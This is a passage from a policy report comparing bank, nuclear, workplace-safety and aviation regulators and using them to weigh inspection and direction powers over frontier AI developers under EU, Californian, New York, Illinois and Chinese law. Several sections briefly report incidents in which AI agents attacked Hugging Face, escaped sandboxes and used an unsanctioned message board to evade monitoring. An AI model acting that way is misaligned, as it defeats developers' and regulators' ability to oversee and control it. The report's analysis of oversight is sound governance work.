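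Tarullo attributes such delays partly to examiners' concern for their careers. An examiner who asks for a formal order and is overruled loses standing with colleagues, and with the bank if it finds out. The bank will probably not fail even without the order, whereas annoying superiors has immediate consequences. Senior officials who want rigorous examinations issue lists of priorities, and examiners work through the list instead of pursuing an unusual risk that is not on it. Banks complain when examiners are too strict, but outsiders can rarely tell when examiners are too lenient. Tarullo accepts that one cannot tell from the banks that failed how many others examiners saved, and that hindsight makes difficult decisions look easy.

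Others put more of the blame on the Federal Reserve's structure. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026) describes a preliminary independent review that Michelle Bowman, the official in charge of supervision, cited in October. According to Bowman, the review found that committees had multiplied, which delayed action and made it unclear who was accountable. The Federal Reserve is now reorganising supervision into five regions, each with one accountable leader.

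The current heads of the banking agencies also think that examiners have spent too much effort on paperwork. OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) summarises a rule that the OCC and FDIC have applied since 2 November. To issue an order against an "unsafe or unsound practice", the agencies must find that the practice is contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation. They must also find that it has materially harmed the bank's finances, or is likely to do so or to put the deposit insurance fund at material risk. They can issue an MRA if such harm "could reasonably be expected", or if the bank has broken a banking law. Examiners may raise lesser concerns as "supervisory observations", which the bank is free to ignore.

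Some courts had used a broader test from 1966, quoted in the Federal Register (2026), that covered imprudent conduct whose "possible consequences" included abnormal risk or loss. The change from "possible" to "likely" matters most for rare disasters. A practice with a 2% chance of ruining a bank each year is dangerous, but ruin is not its likely result, so the agencies would have to argue that the practice puts the insurance fund at material risk.

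Opponents told the agencies that poor procedures are often an early warning of losses. The agencies replied that this did not match their experience, and that they could still act on procedures bad enough to meet the new test. Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Redefine “Unsafe Or Unsound Practices”* (2026) notes that a serious cyber breach could also meet the test if it led customers to withdraw their deposits. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted similar standards through guidance. Its examiners must now specify both the deficiency and the outcome that would cure it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Overhauls Its Approach To Supervision*. This should help banks comply without guessing what examiners want.

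According to The Independent's *Federal Reserve releases new guidance for bank oversight* (2025), Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor, objected that such changes make it harder for examiners to act before it is too late. Barr also criticised Bowman's plan to cut supervisory staff by about 30%. Tarullo partly agrees with the agencies. He accepts that Silicon Valley Bank's examiners concentrated on how the bank managed its liquidity and paid too little attention to how much liquidity it had, and that examiners elsewhere have pressed banks to adopt a "best practice" when their own methods worked as well. But he calls the restriction to material financial risks "badly misguided", because a flawed risk model may do no financial harm until markets turn, and by then an order to fix it is of little use.

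### Nuclear inspectors and the backfit rule

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, stations resident inspectors at the plants. As a condition of their licences, operators must give inspectors free office space and "immediate unfettered access" equivalent to an employee's, and may not warn staff that an inspector has arrived. A government could similarly use licence conditions to obtain the employee-level access that AI evaluators now negotiate by contract.

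The backfit rule (10 CFR 50.109) limits what the NRC can do with this access. A backfit is a change to a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation that results from a new requirement or a new staff interpretation of an old one. The current text generally requires the NRC to prepare a systematic, documented analysis before it imposes a backfit (eCFR). The NRC must find that the change would substantially increase the overall protection of the public. It must also find that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs (FindLaw), which include production lost while the plant is shut for the work.

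A simplified version of the calculation multiplies four numbers:

Benefit = Δf × H × T × V

Here Δf is the reduction in the number of accidents expected per year, H is the harm one accident would do, T is the number of years the plant will keep running, and V is the dollar value of one unit of harm. The NRC measures harm to health in person-rem, a unit of total radiation dose across everyone exposed. In 2022 it raised V from $2,000 to $5,200 per person-rem. It calculated the new figure by multiplying $9 million, the value it used for preventing one death, by an estimated 5.8 cancer deaths per 10,000 person-rem.

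Suppose that an extra cooling pump would reduce the frequency of a severe accident by one in 100,000 per year. The accident would expose local residents to 2 million person-rem, and the plant has 30 years of operation left.

Benefit = 0.00001 × 2,000,000 × 30 × $5,200 = $3.12 million

A pump that costs $2 million to install and run appears worth buying. But analysts usually discount benefits, giving less weight to those that arrive later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the benefit falls to about $2.04 million, barely more than the cost. At 7% it falls to $1.29 million, well below the cost. With the old value of $2,000 per person-rem, the benefit would have been less than the cost even without discounting. Analysts may also count property damage, and if the accident would cause $10 billion of it, the benefit at 7% rises to about $2.53 million, which again exceeds the cost. Even then, the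 NRC would have to decide whether a reduction of one in 100,000 is "substantial".

After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommended filters for the emergency vents of 31 American reactors with similar containment designs. The filters would have cost roughly $15 million per reactor, more than the benefits the staff could quantify. The staff argued that benefits they could not quantify, such as an extra layer of defence, made up the difference. The commissioners did not order the filters and dropped the idea in 2015.

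The cost test applies only to improvements beyond the legal minimum. NRC guidelines from 1990 describe two exceptions: changes that bring a plant into compliance with existing requirements, and changes necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, including when the NRC redefines what is adequate. If adequate protection requires a change, the NRC must order it whatever it costs, though it still has to document its reasons. A federal appeals court threw out an earlier version of the rule in 1987 because it let the NRC consider costs when deciding what was adequate. If several methods would provide adequate protection, the operator ordinarily chooses among them, and the NRC may consider cost if it has to prescribe one.

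The NRC used this exception in 2012 when it ordered plants to prepare to keep their reactors cool after losing all normal power, for example with portable pumps and generators. No single number defines adequate protection, so the commissioners judge whether they have to weigh costs. But an agency cannot simply assert that the exception applies. NRC's *Backfitting and Issue Finality Assessment* describes a proposal to require plants to be able to estimate radiation doses from several sources at once. The NRC removed the requirement after a commenter objected that the agency had not shown it was necessary for adequate protection. The NRC had treated the requirement as a backfit even though it would have produced information. Under a similar rule for AI, an order to build a new monitoring tool might need the same justification as an order to change a model. The NRC must also justify many of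 its requests for information, but under a lighter test that weighs the burden against the possible importance for safety.

The limits on the NRC's power to order changes may soon become stricter. In May 2025 the president ordered the agency to set stringent thresholds for changes to reactor designs, and American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* reports that it has proposed amendments in response. The amendments are part of a package from July 2026. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the commissioners hope to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The agency is also losing the people who make these judgements. In FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*, Commissioner Bradley Crowell says that the most senior and experienced staff have left and that "interns and fellows" will replace them.

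Like the Federal Reserve, the NRC has sometimes had enough information and authority but acted late. In 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year, so that the operator could check for cracks like those found at other reactors. The operator wanted to wait until it refuelled in the spring, and the NRC and the operator compromised on 16 February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had agreed to wait largely to spare the operator expense.

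### British inspectors' notices

Under Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, an individual inspector can issue a binding order on the spot. Inspectors may also enter a workplace at any reasonable time without a warrant, take samples, copy documents and require people to answer questions. Prosecutors cannot use those answers against the person who gave them, which makes it safer for staff to be frank.

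The Act lets inspectors serve two kinds of notice. An inspector may serve an improvement notice if they believe that someone is breaking safety law, or has broken it and is likely to do so again. The notice identifies the breach and sets a deadline of at least 21 days to fix it. A prohibition notice stops an activity that, in the inspector's opinion, involves a risk of serious personal injury. An inspector can serve one even if nobody has broken the law, and it can take effect immediately.

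Neither notice has to specify the remedy. The Act lets inspectors suggest measures and offer a choice between ways of fixing the problem. In practice, notices often list some steps and allow any "equally effective" alternative. An inspector might use such a notice to tell an AI developer that agents it uses internally can reach the open internet without detection, give it 30 days to prevent this, and let it choose between tighter sandboxes, better monitoring and withdrawing the agents.

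The company can appeal to an employment tribunal. An appeal suspends an improvement notice, but a prohibition notice normally stays in force. In 2013 inspectors on a Chevron oil platform in the North Sea judged that corrosion had made the stairs and walkways to the helicopter deck dangerous and served a prohibition notice. Tests that Chevron later commissioned showed that the metal had been strong enough. The UK Supreme Court held in 2018 that the tribunal could take these tests into account and cancel the notice. An inspector can therefore act on a reasonable suspicion, and the company can have the notice cancelled if later evidence disproves it.

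The employer stays responsible for protecting its workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", whether or not an inspector has visited. Courts read this as requiring a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. British officials have suggested that costs between two and ten times the benefit may be acceptable, depending on the risk. The $2 million pump with a discounted benefit of $1.29 million fails the American test, but a British operator would probably have to install it.

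### Aircraft certification and approval regulation

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has compared AI to aviation, which relies on approval regulation. A company must give the regulator evidence that an activity meets a standard, and may not proceed until the regulator accepts it. An aircraft maker, for example, needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for each new design. If the evidence is missing or unclear, the FAA does not certify the design, whereas a bank can usually continue a doubtful practice until an examiner makes a case against it.

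This reverses the incentive to avoid testing that Coglianese and Lazer identified, because a firm that doesn't test cannot sell. Firms that do test can still present their results selectively, and the regulator may not have the staff to check them all.

Because the FAA is short of staff, it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf. It delegated much of the work on Boeing's 737 MAX in this way. The aircraft had a new system, MCAS, that automatically pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated the nose was too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing first intended it for rare manoeuvres at high speed, but later extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. Key FAA engineers did not learn the full extent of the change. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the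 system activated wrongly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. A committee of the House of Representatives later found that Boeing had not told the FAA about this result.

A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA ordered changes to the flight manual but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. That December, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, and the FAA grounded the model three days later. The FAA had certified the plane on incomplete information. After the first crash it knew much more and had clear authority to act, but it waited, as the Federal Reserve and NRC had.

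A law passed in December 2020 requires aircraft makers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gives the FAA more say over which of their employees check designs on its behalf. The FAA still delegates these checks because it could not easily hire enough engineers to replace those employees.

Once the FAA has approved an aircraft design, it must justify changing it. To issue an airworthiness directive, which can require repairs or inspections across a fleet, the FAA must find an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same type. Owners may propose another way to reach the same level of safety. If existing standards do not cover some features of a new design, the FAA can write "special conditions" for that design alone, usually after asking for public comments.

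### Supervising AI developers

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues for supervising AI companies much as the United States supervises banks. A law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Officials would start by receiving regular reports on the developer's safety measures and test results. They could then ask for more documents and sit in on internal meetings. At first they would mainly spread good practices from one company to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

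Wills expects this to work better than fixed rules because the technology changes quickly and many of its most serious risks are still speculative. Officials could learn about the companies before deciding what to require of them. But Wills recognises that their discretion could lead to arbitrary decisions, leave companies unsure how to comply, and let officials obstruct useful products or become too friendly with the industry. Hackers might also target the agency for the secrets it held.

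In a longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that supervision should be used only if no other approach can achieve the objective, the objective matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could succeed. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. The first is the hardest to establish because governments have barely tried the alternatives. Mandatory audits, combined with heavy liability for accidents, might achieve much of the same result while giving officials less discretion.

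One demanding form of supervision assigns a permanent team to each company and collects information continuously rather than at fixed intervals. Bank and nuclear regulators both work this way. The argument for doing the same in AI is that serious risks can arise between releases. The model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face was an internal research model, so an inspector who checked only products before their release would not have examined it. Most of the evidence is digital, so the team could work remotely, though for security it might have to examine model weights at the developer's offices.

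Such teams are expensive, so they make sense only where accidents could be very damaging and there are few companies to watch. Frontier AI fits that description better than most industries. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the largest bank holding companies. Assigning that many to each of six AI developers would take 90 to 120 people. The budget would be trivial compared with what the companies spend, but an agency might struggle to find that many experts who would accept a government salary.

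Officials who work with one company for years may come to see its problems as the company does. Rotating them at least every five years would help, as would having them compare how several companies handle the same problem. Many people also propose a waiting period before officials may take a job with a company they have supervised. Tarullo doubts that the hope of such jobs makes bank examiners lenient, because banks have more use for rigorous employees than for compliant ones. If the same is true of AI companies, a long waiting period might deter good recruits more than it keeps officials independent.

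The banking and nuclear cases suggest two further features for an AI law. The agency should have moderate remedies, because officials who can only shut a company down will often do nothing. It should also have to decide quickly when its staff raise a serious concern. After the 2023 bank failures, the Government Accountability Office called for clearer procedures for escalating such concerns. Tarullo supports naming the officials who must decide and giving them deadlines, but does not expect this to remove examiners' fear of being overruled. Tarullo has more hope for AI tools that would search a bank's records for risks that nobody had listed. Examiners would then have to investigate each warning and record what they did about it. An AI regulator could do the same with developers' logs.

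### Orders without settled engineering standards

The access rights of these four regimes would transfer to AI more easily than their tests for issuing orders. Wills points out that nuclear power and aviation, like AI, are complex technologies whose regulators know less than the industry. But engineers in those fields have largely agreed on how to measure danger. Under FAA guidance, a failure that could destroy an airliner is acceptable only if it is expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nuclear engineers estimate accident frequencies from decades of records on pumps and valves. AI developers have no comparable record of how often a model with a given test score causes a disaster.

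This makes a backfit rule hard to apply. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $50 million a year and the disaster it might prevent would cost $100 billion. The safeguard pays for itself if it reduces the yearly probability of the disaster by at least one in 2,000. One expert might estimate the reduction at one in 200, which makes the safeguard worth $500 million a year, and another at one in 200,000, which makes it worth $500,000. A regulator that had to prove the benefits justified the cost could almost never act, but the test would hardly restrain a regulator that could adopt any estimate it liked. An exception for adequate protection would avoid the calculation, but somebody would still have to decide how much protection is adequate.

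The new American banking test would have a similar effect. It refers to generally accepted standards of prudent operation, and AI has few of these. Developers' safety frameworks have elements in common, but each company chooses its own thresholds. A regulator that had to show serious harm was likely also could not act against a small chance of catastrophe, which is the main reason to supervise frontier developers.

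British notices would transfer better because they depend on an official's reasonable opinion about a specific danger and can leave the remedy to the company. An inspector who sees agents escape from a sandbox can conclude, without an agreed theory of AI safety, that they should stop running until the company has fixed the sandbox. Appeals would be harder than in the Chevron case, where the company could test its metal against a published standard for strength. A developer could show that its new sandbox stopped the same agents in 10,000 trials, but not that it would stop a more capable model, and the tribunal would have no standard for how many trials are enough.

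Approval regulation would put the burden of this uncertainty on the developer, which is an advantage if releasing a dangerous model would be much worse than delaying a safe one. But an agency with no settled standard might approve almost everything because it could not explain a refusal, or almost nothing because it could not rule out disaster. It would also have to decide what counts as a new design. An airliner's design may stay in production for decades, whereas OpenAI planned to replace one model within a month. Requiring approval for every update could stop developers from fixing faults quickly, but if updates were exempt, the model in use might soon have little in common with the one approved.

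The FAA's special conditions offer a partial solution. An AI regulator could set temporary requirements for one new capability, publish its reasons where security allows, and revise the requirements as evidence accumulates. The greatest risk would come from prescribing the same safeguard for every developer. If every developer had to use the same type of classifier and attackers got around it, every model would be exposed at once. If companies chose their own remedies, they would be less likely to fail in the same way, and inspectors could compare the results before anyone wrote a common standard.

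## How AI laws in force divide the two powers

The European Union's AI Act lets officials test a general-purpose AI model and, if necessary, make its developer withdraw it. Laws in California, New York and Illinois mainly require frontier developers to publish information, report incidents and follow their own safety frameworks. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. In China, inspectors can demand explanations of a model's data and algorithms, and the rules list further training as a remedy.

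### From a request to a recall in the EU

The European Commission, the EU's executive, oversees developers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the Commission may request the records that the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to check whether they comply, even if it does not suspect a breach. The request must state its purpose, the information wanted, the deadline and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

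*Article 92* lets the AI Office test a model when the developer's documents are not enough to show whether the developer complies, or when the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models. An alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists will often prompt such an investigation, but the Office can begin without one. Before testing a model, the Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may appoint outside experts and request access to the model through an API or to its source code.

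*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows this access to include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The European Commission can set a minimum connection speed, which addresses the kind of token limit that constrained the Hugging Face investigators at first. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would record the officials' tests, so that the tests stay secret. When choosing experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, though such a contract does not automatically disqualify them.

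The EU's rights to question people are weaker. None of the three articles on investigating and correcting general-purpose models lets officials enter a developer's offices or summon its staff. The AI Office can ask about internal tests and safeguards in a "structured dialogue" before it requests access to a model, but it may never hear from an engineer whom the company prefers to leave out.

Article 93 gives the Commission its power to direct developers. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a developer comply with its basic duties, such as documentation, or reduce a risk. It may also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before requesting that a developer reduce a risk, the Commission must have evaluated the model under Article 92 and found a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. The text sets no such condition for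 a recall, even though a recall would usually cost the developer far more. The principle of proportionality partly makes up for this, since the Commission would often need an evaluation to show that a milder measure was not enough.

Although the Act uses the word "request", Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that does not carry out a requested measure. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

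A developer can avoid a formal request by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and declare the matter closed. For example, if an evaluation showed that a model helps novices break into hospital networks, the developer might offer to install a particular classifier and allow only vetted customers to use the model for security work. Once binding, the commitment to install that classifier is in effect a design rule, though the developer chose the design. Officials therefore don't have to invent a safeguard for a system they know less well than its makers do. However, the developer may offer whatever is cheapest, and the AI Office may lack the expertise to ask for more.

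The Commission can act faster in an emergency. Under the implementing regulation, it may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence, at first sight, shows a breach of the Act. It can do this without first evaluating the model or opening formal proceedings. Developers might challenge this power in court, because Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures and the Commission adopted the regulation under provisions that let it settle the details of evaluations and fining procedures. A court could decide that those provisions do not allow the Commission to give itself the power to block a product.

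Developers have more procedural protection against fines than against requested measures. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the whole evidence file, but the developer sees a version without other companies' secrets. For requested measures, a recital in the Act (European Union, 2024) gives developers the same rights that EU product-safety law gives manufacturers. These normally include at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, unless the matter is urgent.

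The Commission's consolidated text shows no changes to the three articles from the Digital Omnibus, which amended other parts of the Act in July 2026. The articles still focus on the market, so a developer could recall a model from customers but keep using it internally. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale.

### What the Commission has obtained so far

Before its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, the Commission relied on developers to cooperate voluntarily. In May, several outlets reported that OpenAI was giving it access to a new model while Anthropic was holding back Mythos, a model whose use the company had restricted because it was so good at finding security flaws. MT Newswires' *OpenAI to Grant EU Regulators Access to Latest AI Model* (2026) attributes the news to Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, who spoke at an 11 May briefing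 that the EU had posted online. Regnier welcomed OpenAI's "intent" to give access and said the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times.

Some headlines claimed more than the briefing supports. OpenAI had offered access, but IAPP's headline was *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI's intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026) adds that Regnier could not yet say which EU body would receive the access. OpenAI's own account, *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, describes its work with European agencies as part of a programme it launched that month to equip defenders against cyberattacks. Helping a cyber agency defend hospitals or power grids is different from letting a regulator check whether the developer obeys the law.

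Regnier had also said that once the AI Office's powers began, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed to. In September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5, more than three months after Anthropic proposed it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) attributes the delay to negotiations over the type and scope of access, which White House restrictions on foreign users complicated. Although EU law by then allowed for access equal to an employee's, ENISA was testing a version obtained by negotiation and did not have the newer Mythos 5.1. Export policy could also leave an American developer unable to satisfy one country's rules without breaking another's.

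The AI Office has used its formal powers mainly to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests by then. Some requests concerned security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later told dpa that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients.

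The questions have since become more specific. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, how these affected the EU, and what they had changed in response. The Commission reportedly also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Answers to that question could reveal design choices, such as how much reasoning a model does without writing it out, well before anyone tells the developers to change them.

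According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the matter expect the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. They said the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's research exemption. The Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It has announced no evaluation under Article 92 and no measure under Article 93, so outsiders cannot yet judge how it would use either power.

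### California trusts first

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, leaves engineering decisions to developers. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in ineffective policies, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore relies on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies are supposed to verify the developers' claims. The state collects this evidence so that it can write better rules later.

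California Legislature's *SB 53* places its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, implement and publish a safety framework, and update it every year. The framework has to explain how the company tests for catastrophic risk, when it considers its safeguards adequate and how it protects unreleased weights. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. With each new frontier model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe outside evaluators' role in them.

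SB 53 also gives officials some information about models that the public never sees. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Officials don't receive the test results, and the law gives them no right to run their own tests.

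SB 53 does not let the state order a developer to retrain a model, add a safeguard or postpone a release. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) states that legislators intend to create more transparency, and that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care". The attorney general enforces the law by seeking civil penalties, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) notes. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

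SB 53 restricts engineering indirectly because a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. If OpenAI broke the release conditions in its Preparedness Framework, for instance, it would risk a penalty. It could avoid the penalty by weakening the framework first, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. This makes it harder for developers to drop a commitment quietly, but may also encourage them to promise less. Singer and colleagues write that California still has to decide how much detail to require in frameworks.

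Under Coglianese and Lazer's model, the penalty alone appears too small to make a developer keep an expensive promise. If keeping a promise means a delay that costs $50 million, even a guaranteed fine of $1 million will not change the decision, although several violations, bad publicity or private lawsuits might. The attorney general may also be able to seek a court order requiring the developer to keep its promise, in addition to a fine. California's unfair competition law lets judges prohibit unlawful business practices, and a judge might treat a breach of SB 53 as one.

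Verification is the weaker half of California's approach. SB 53 creates no inspectors and requires no audits, though it protects employees who report dangers and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can also subpoena records under the general powers of state departments. Singer and colleagues, one of whom now works at the state's Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, accept that California must improve its ability to carry out evaluations and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

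### Why the Hugging Face breach was not clearly reportable

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attack on Hugging Face might seem an obvious example. The legal definition, however, is narrow:

- Unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury.
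- Loss of control of a frontier model also counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk counts if that risk has actually materialised, which refers back to the thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion.
- Deception counts if a model uses it against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

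The breach injured nobody, and there is no sign of damage approaching $1 billion. That leaves deception as the only plausible ground for a mandatory report. The agents had used an unsanctioned message board, which arguably helped them escape monitoring. A report would be mandatory only if their conduct also deceived OpenAI and showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. OpenAI would judge this first, using evidence that the state did not have.

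SB 53's compute threshold creates another gap. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and for any earlier model it builds on. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below that threshold, so an incident involving one of them might not count under the law, however dangerous the model was. The EU presumes systemic risk from 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

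European officials learned of the incidents sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic each told the Commission about their own incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident also focuses on actual harm to people, property, infrastructure or fundamental rights. But both companies have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which calls for an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. A Californian rule that covered unauthorised access to another organisation's systems would close the gap without giving the state any say over how developers build their agents.

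### New York's regulator and Illinois's auditors

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act lost some of its direction power before it was finalized. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble California's SB 53. She had objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, dropped the ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amended act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as SB 53.

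New York's law still differs from California's in two important ways. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. New York is also setting up an office to oversee the law, housed in its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that charges on large developers will fund oversight, so New York may find it easier to hire specialists than a state that relies on its general budget. The office shares enforcement with the attorney general, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

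The office can also write rules, a power that *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) treats as one of the ways the law departs from California's model. The office could probably use that power to require more detailed reports, but a rule restoring the ban on unreasonably risky releases would be much harder to defend. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a health agency's restrictions on smoking in public places, partly because the agency had made a policy choice on which legislators had repeatedly failed to agree. A developer could point out that the legislature had considered the ban on risky releases and then removed it.

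Illinois went further on inspection with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Large developers must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to DLA Piper (2026), the rest of the law closely follows California's and New York's, including the duty to implement, comply with and publish a framework. Earlier drafts of the RAISE Act had contained a similar audit requirement. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) attributes its removal to heavy influence from industry.

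According to Cooley (2026), SB 315 moves from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to demonstrate that their processes work as intended. That is a real advance on California, where years could pass before anyone outside a company checked whether staff followed its framework. But the auditor checks a developer against the developer's own standards. If one framework requires 10,000 adversarial tests before release and another requires "appropriate testing", the company with the vaguer promise will find it easier to pass. The audit also depends on access. To verify a promise to monitor internal agents, for example, an auditor would need to see logs and alerts and talk to the people who respond to them.

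The audit duty in Illinois's SB 315 starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalties are the same as in New York. An auditor who finds that a safeguard has failed cannot order the company to fix it, but the finding may still help the attorney general, who would otherwise have to build a case from published documents, subpoenas or a whistleblower's account.

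### Explanation and retraining in China

Chinese authorities have both powers over generative AI services, under interim measures that the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023. Article 19 lets officials inspect a service. The provider must cooperate and, on request, explain the sources, size and types of its training data, its rules for labelling data, and how its algorithms work. It must also give inspectors the technical and data support they need. Inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential.

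Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training of the model, and report to the authorities. An American or European regulator would more commonly demand a result and let the engineers decide whether to retrain, filter or restrict access. The Chinese text also leaves engineers some choice, because it gives training only as an example. A stricter draft from April 2023 would have required providers to train the model within three months not to produce the same content again. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious, officials can suspend the service.

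Technical guidance from 2024 sets numerical thresholds for these broad duties. Developers should reject a source of training data if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful. A model should give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of test questions, and refuse at least 95% of a list of questions it ought to refuse. The limit on data is a design rule, and the tests are outcome standards. A national standard on the same subject followed in November 2025, two months after separate rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect.

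China's measures show that a government can put inspection rights and an engineering remedy in one short set of rules. They are weaker evidence that combining the two would prevent catastrophic accidents. Officials designed the measures largely to control what chatbots tell the public, including about politics, and can check that by reading the chatbots' answers. Checking whether an agent will behave well when it gains access to another company's network would be much harder. The measures also exclude models that a developer does not offer to the public in China, so they would not cover a Chinese laboratory's internal research model.

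The table compares the strongest form of each power in the five laws.

| Law | Strongest inspection power | Strongest direction power | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Officials test the model, with access up to an employee's | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Officials receive incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk | None, but developers must follow their own frameworks | $1 million per violation |
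| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | A dedicated office receives reports and can write rules | None, but developers must follow their own frameworks | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Independent auditors check compliance every year from 2028 | None, but developers must follow their own frameworks | $1 million, then $3 million |
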